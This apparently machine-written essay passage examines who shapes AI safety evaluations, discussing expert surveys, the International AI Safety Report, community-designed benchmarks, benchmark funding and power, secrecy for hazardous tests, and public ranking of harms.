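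Five interviews can show that these doubts exist and suggest reasons for them, but not how common they are. Li and colleagues recruited the developers through professional contacts and social media, not at random. Even in a random sample, finding that one developer in five updates his benchmark would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 72%. The developers worked mostly on topics like mental health, bias and toxicity, so their experience may not apply to tests for cyberattacks or weapons.

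Li and colleagues recommend that a body such as NIST collect information on which benchmarks people use. Collecting it would cost little compared with building new benchmarks, and would give benchmark authors a reason to maintain the ones that matter.

### Which experts get a say

Evaluators can also cite expert opinion to justify what they measure. How much weight this opinion deserves depends on which experts took part and what the organisers asked them.

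For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts in spring 2023 to rate 50 safety practices for companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities. Of the 51 who replied, 98% supported each of these three practices: testing for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, and third-party audits of models. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. The researchers looked for people with a record in the field and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggest that future surveys also include, for example, safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power.

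The survey is good evidence that insiders already wanted dangerous-capability tests before the Bletchley summit, but it doesn't help in choosing a metric, because someone who wanted to test for knowledge of weapons and someone who wanted to test for manipulation could both tick "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. Support was weaker for notifying affected people before releasing a powerful model, which averaged 0.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for dangerous-capability tests.

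Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 risks, which is closer to what a test designer needs to know. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read each other's answers, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. After three rounds in late 2025, two risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before.

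The rating scale contains value judgements. It defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Taken literally, this equates one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that the different definitions of each level may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move some risks above or below the 10% threshold used in the headline results. The percentages describe what the experts believed, and nobody has checked them against events.

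The panel of AI experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, but neither group had a vote on which risks were worst. A ranking like this also can't serve directly as a list of tests. No test of a model can measure competition between developers or the concentration of power, which both ranked in the top five.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out of the broadest expert process, with more than 100 expert contributors. It is the second edition of a report that governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment but not overrule the independent writing team. The reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The civil society groups can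 speak up for the public, but members of the public took no direct part.

The report's scope signals to policymakers which risks deserve attention, although it doesn't prescribe tests. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, among other risks. After a consultation, the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel was to cover the broader ones. This division is sensible as long as nobody uses the 2026 edition as a complete list of what to measure.

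These processes overlap, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. At least six people who wrote the international report also co-wrote the Delphi study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on the international report, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, sat on the Singapore steering committee. The Singapore organisers kept the points on which participants broadly agreed. This approach could easily leave out a harm that a few people consider urgent but most have never encountered.

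### Tests that communities helped to write

AI experts may know little about the people a model affects. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) involved communities in writing the criteria for scoring AI-generated pictures of objects that matter to them. One of these objects was the braille notetaker, a portable device with either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard. A picture of either is accurate, but blind participants consistently preferred the braille version, which better reflects their tactile culture and fits their campaigns for more public investment in accessible technology. Someone comparing the pictures with reference photographs would have missed this preference.

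The example also shows why preferences need their own score. If a single score covers both accuracy and preference, a low result could mean the model drew the device wrongly or that it drew the less popular version correctly. The researchers suggest a cheaper form of participation, in which community members check criteria drafted by a language model. This would catch obvious mistakes, but people who only react to a draft may not notice what is missing from it.

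Community members had a larger role in Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). They contributed to the data, and their views and those of health experts shaped the categories and judgements used in the evaluation. On ordinary crowdwork platforms, by contrast, companies set the terms and decide which answers are acceptable. The researchers say Samiksha reflects people's information needs, cultural norms and circumstances better than existing tests do. For example, advice to see a specialist tomorrow may be medically correct but useless to someone who lives two days from a hospital. Medical experts are still necessary, because a remedy that everyone in a community trusts may be dangerous. The researchers' claim would be stronger if Samiksha scores also predicted which chatbot serves patients better.

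Community concerns need to be tested repeatedly, because developers keep releasing new models. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that the findings of public workshops often end up in written reports instead of repeatable tests. Software engineers rerun old tests after every change to check that fixed faults haven't returned, and the paper proposes doing the same for community concerns. If a workshop found that a health chatbot gives advice that users can't afford to follow, the organisers could turn the complaint into 50 prompts with an agreed standard for judging the answers, and run them on every new version.

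This takes money, and often a rule that makes somebody do it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares the situation with drug trials, which for years included too few women. In 1993 a guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration made including women a standing expectation, after goodwill had failed to solve the problem. The note calls for regular funding for evaluation outside the West, and for every benchmark to state which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes that researchers accompany every overall score with at least one evaluation in which the affected people define success.

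### The argument that benchmarks give power

Branford and Kraft argue that better participation won't be enough while a few wealthy organisations control the benchmarks that matter. A high score on a popular benchmark brings customers, citations and trust, so researchers work to improve their scores. The companies with the most computing power usually score highest, and researchers have less reason to work on anything the benchmark doesn't measure, such as languages with few speakers.

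Branford and Kraft describe this as a form of injustice, using categories from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Large companies profit from researchers' work (exploitation), and researchers with other priorities or too little computing power lose influence (marginalisation). Even skilled researchers have to follow rules they didn't help make (powerlessness), and one culture's standards pass for neutral ones (cultural imperialism). Nobody needs to intend any of this, but Branford and Kraft consider it avoidable because the leading companies could change the system and don't.

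Critics' best evidence of misused influence is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and used it to promote its o3 model in December 2024, but the two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. None of this proves that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of the o3 results should have known who paid for the test.

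Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make a similar argument in economic terms. In their model, the public can't observe an AI system's true quality q and sees only a benchmark score s:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, for instance from leaked answers, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. When the validity halves, the noise in the score doubles. The validity is a sum over all the tasks in the benchmark:

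B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Each task has a weight ω, a difficulty θ and an exposure z, which ranges from 0 (secret) to 1 (fully predictable by developers). The function φ is largest when θ matches c, the ability of the best models, so a task loses value as c rises above θ.

A company can raise its score by building a better model or by influencing how much each task counts, most simply by getting a task added or dropped. Companies are more tempted to do this when more sales and regulatory approvals depend on the result. In the earlier example, Model A's developer would want more harmful requests in the test, and Model B's developer would want an even balance.

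The equations make the argument precise but don't test it, because the conclusions follow from what Esposito and Zhang assume about costs and incentives. A shared test also lets outsiders check a powerful company's claims, as the US government's centre did with DeepSeek's, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. But they are right on the practical point that whoever pays for a benchmark or picks its tasks has influence that others should be able to see, and readers can accept this even if they reject the language of oppression.

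### Why some tests need specialists and secrecy

Esposito and Zhang also argue that specialists should have a large role, because few people can write tasks that still challenge the best models. They would not expect 10,000 ordinary labellers to replace 100 outstanding experts. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The premium over the experts' normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests only indirectly that the skill is scarce, because the data cover AI training work as well as evaluation, and micro1 sells this kind of labour.

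The case for specialists is strongest for dangerous capabilities, because a panel of citizens can't write or mark questions about assembling a virus. Publishing such questions could help attackers and would lead to contamination. To limit contamination, Esposito and Zhang recommend that a testing organisation keep its current tasks secret but disclose who governs the test, how it chooses experts, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old tasks.

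The same approach works for hazardous tasks, and openness could go further than Esposito and Zhang propose. An institute can publish how it scores partial help, how many attempts it allows and how it weights biological against cyber risks without revealing any questions. Keeping these choices secret does not protect anyone from an attack. A few independent reviewers with security clearance could then confirm that the hidden tasks match the published description.

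### Letting the public rank the harms

One way to combine these arguments is to have the public rank the harms and specialists build the tests. For example, 100 people might rank three harms from worst to least bad. Each group would do what it is qualified to do, although the organisers could still influence the outcome.

| Number of people | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fraud | Discrimination | Biological weapons |
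| 35 | Biological weapons | Discrimination | Fraud |
| 25 | Discrimination | Biological weapons | Fraud |

Fraud comes first if the organisers count only first choices. But 60 of the 100 people consider both discrimination and biological weapons worse than fraud, so in direct comparisons fraud comes last and discrimination first. The organisers should announce the counting rule before anyone votes.

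Whoever writes the list of harms also has a lot of power, so participants should be able to add to it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* distinguishes searching for known kinds of failure, which suits automated tools, from discovering harms that nobody has listed yet. People outside the industry can contribute most to the second task, because they use AI in situations developers don't see.

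The public's ranking of harms shouldn't alone determine what evaluators test. Most people have experience of fraud but not of biological weapons, so they may underestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Specialists could therefore reserve part of the testing budget for a short list of catastrophic harms and publicly explain why each one is on it. The public's ranking would guide how evaluators spend the rest. The list would need a strict limit, because specialists could otherwise gradually expand it until they again controlled all the testing.

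Specialists also face value judgements once they start work. If the public ranks fraud first, somebody still has to decide whether writing a scam email is as bad as imitating a relative's voice, and how many honest marketers a chatbot may turn away. The specialists should take these questions back to the public in concrete terms. For the two chatbots described at the start, they could ask a citizens' panel how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. Model A is the better choice if the panel says more than about 2,000, and Model B if it says fewer. The panel might well give a high number for weapons and a low one for spam.

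The panel should also check a sample of the final labels to make sure the automatic judge applied the panel's definition of harm. Convening a new panel for every model would take too long, but the same weights could be used for a year or so if no new threat appears. When the panel and the specialists disagree about the weights, the institute can publish the results under both sets. If the same model ranks first under both, a buyer doesn't need to settle the dispute.
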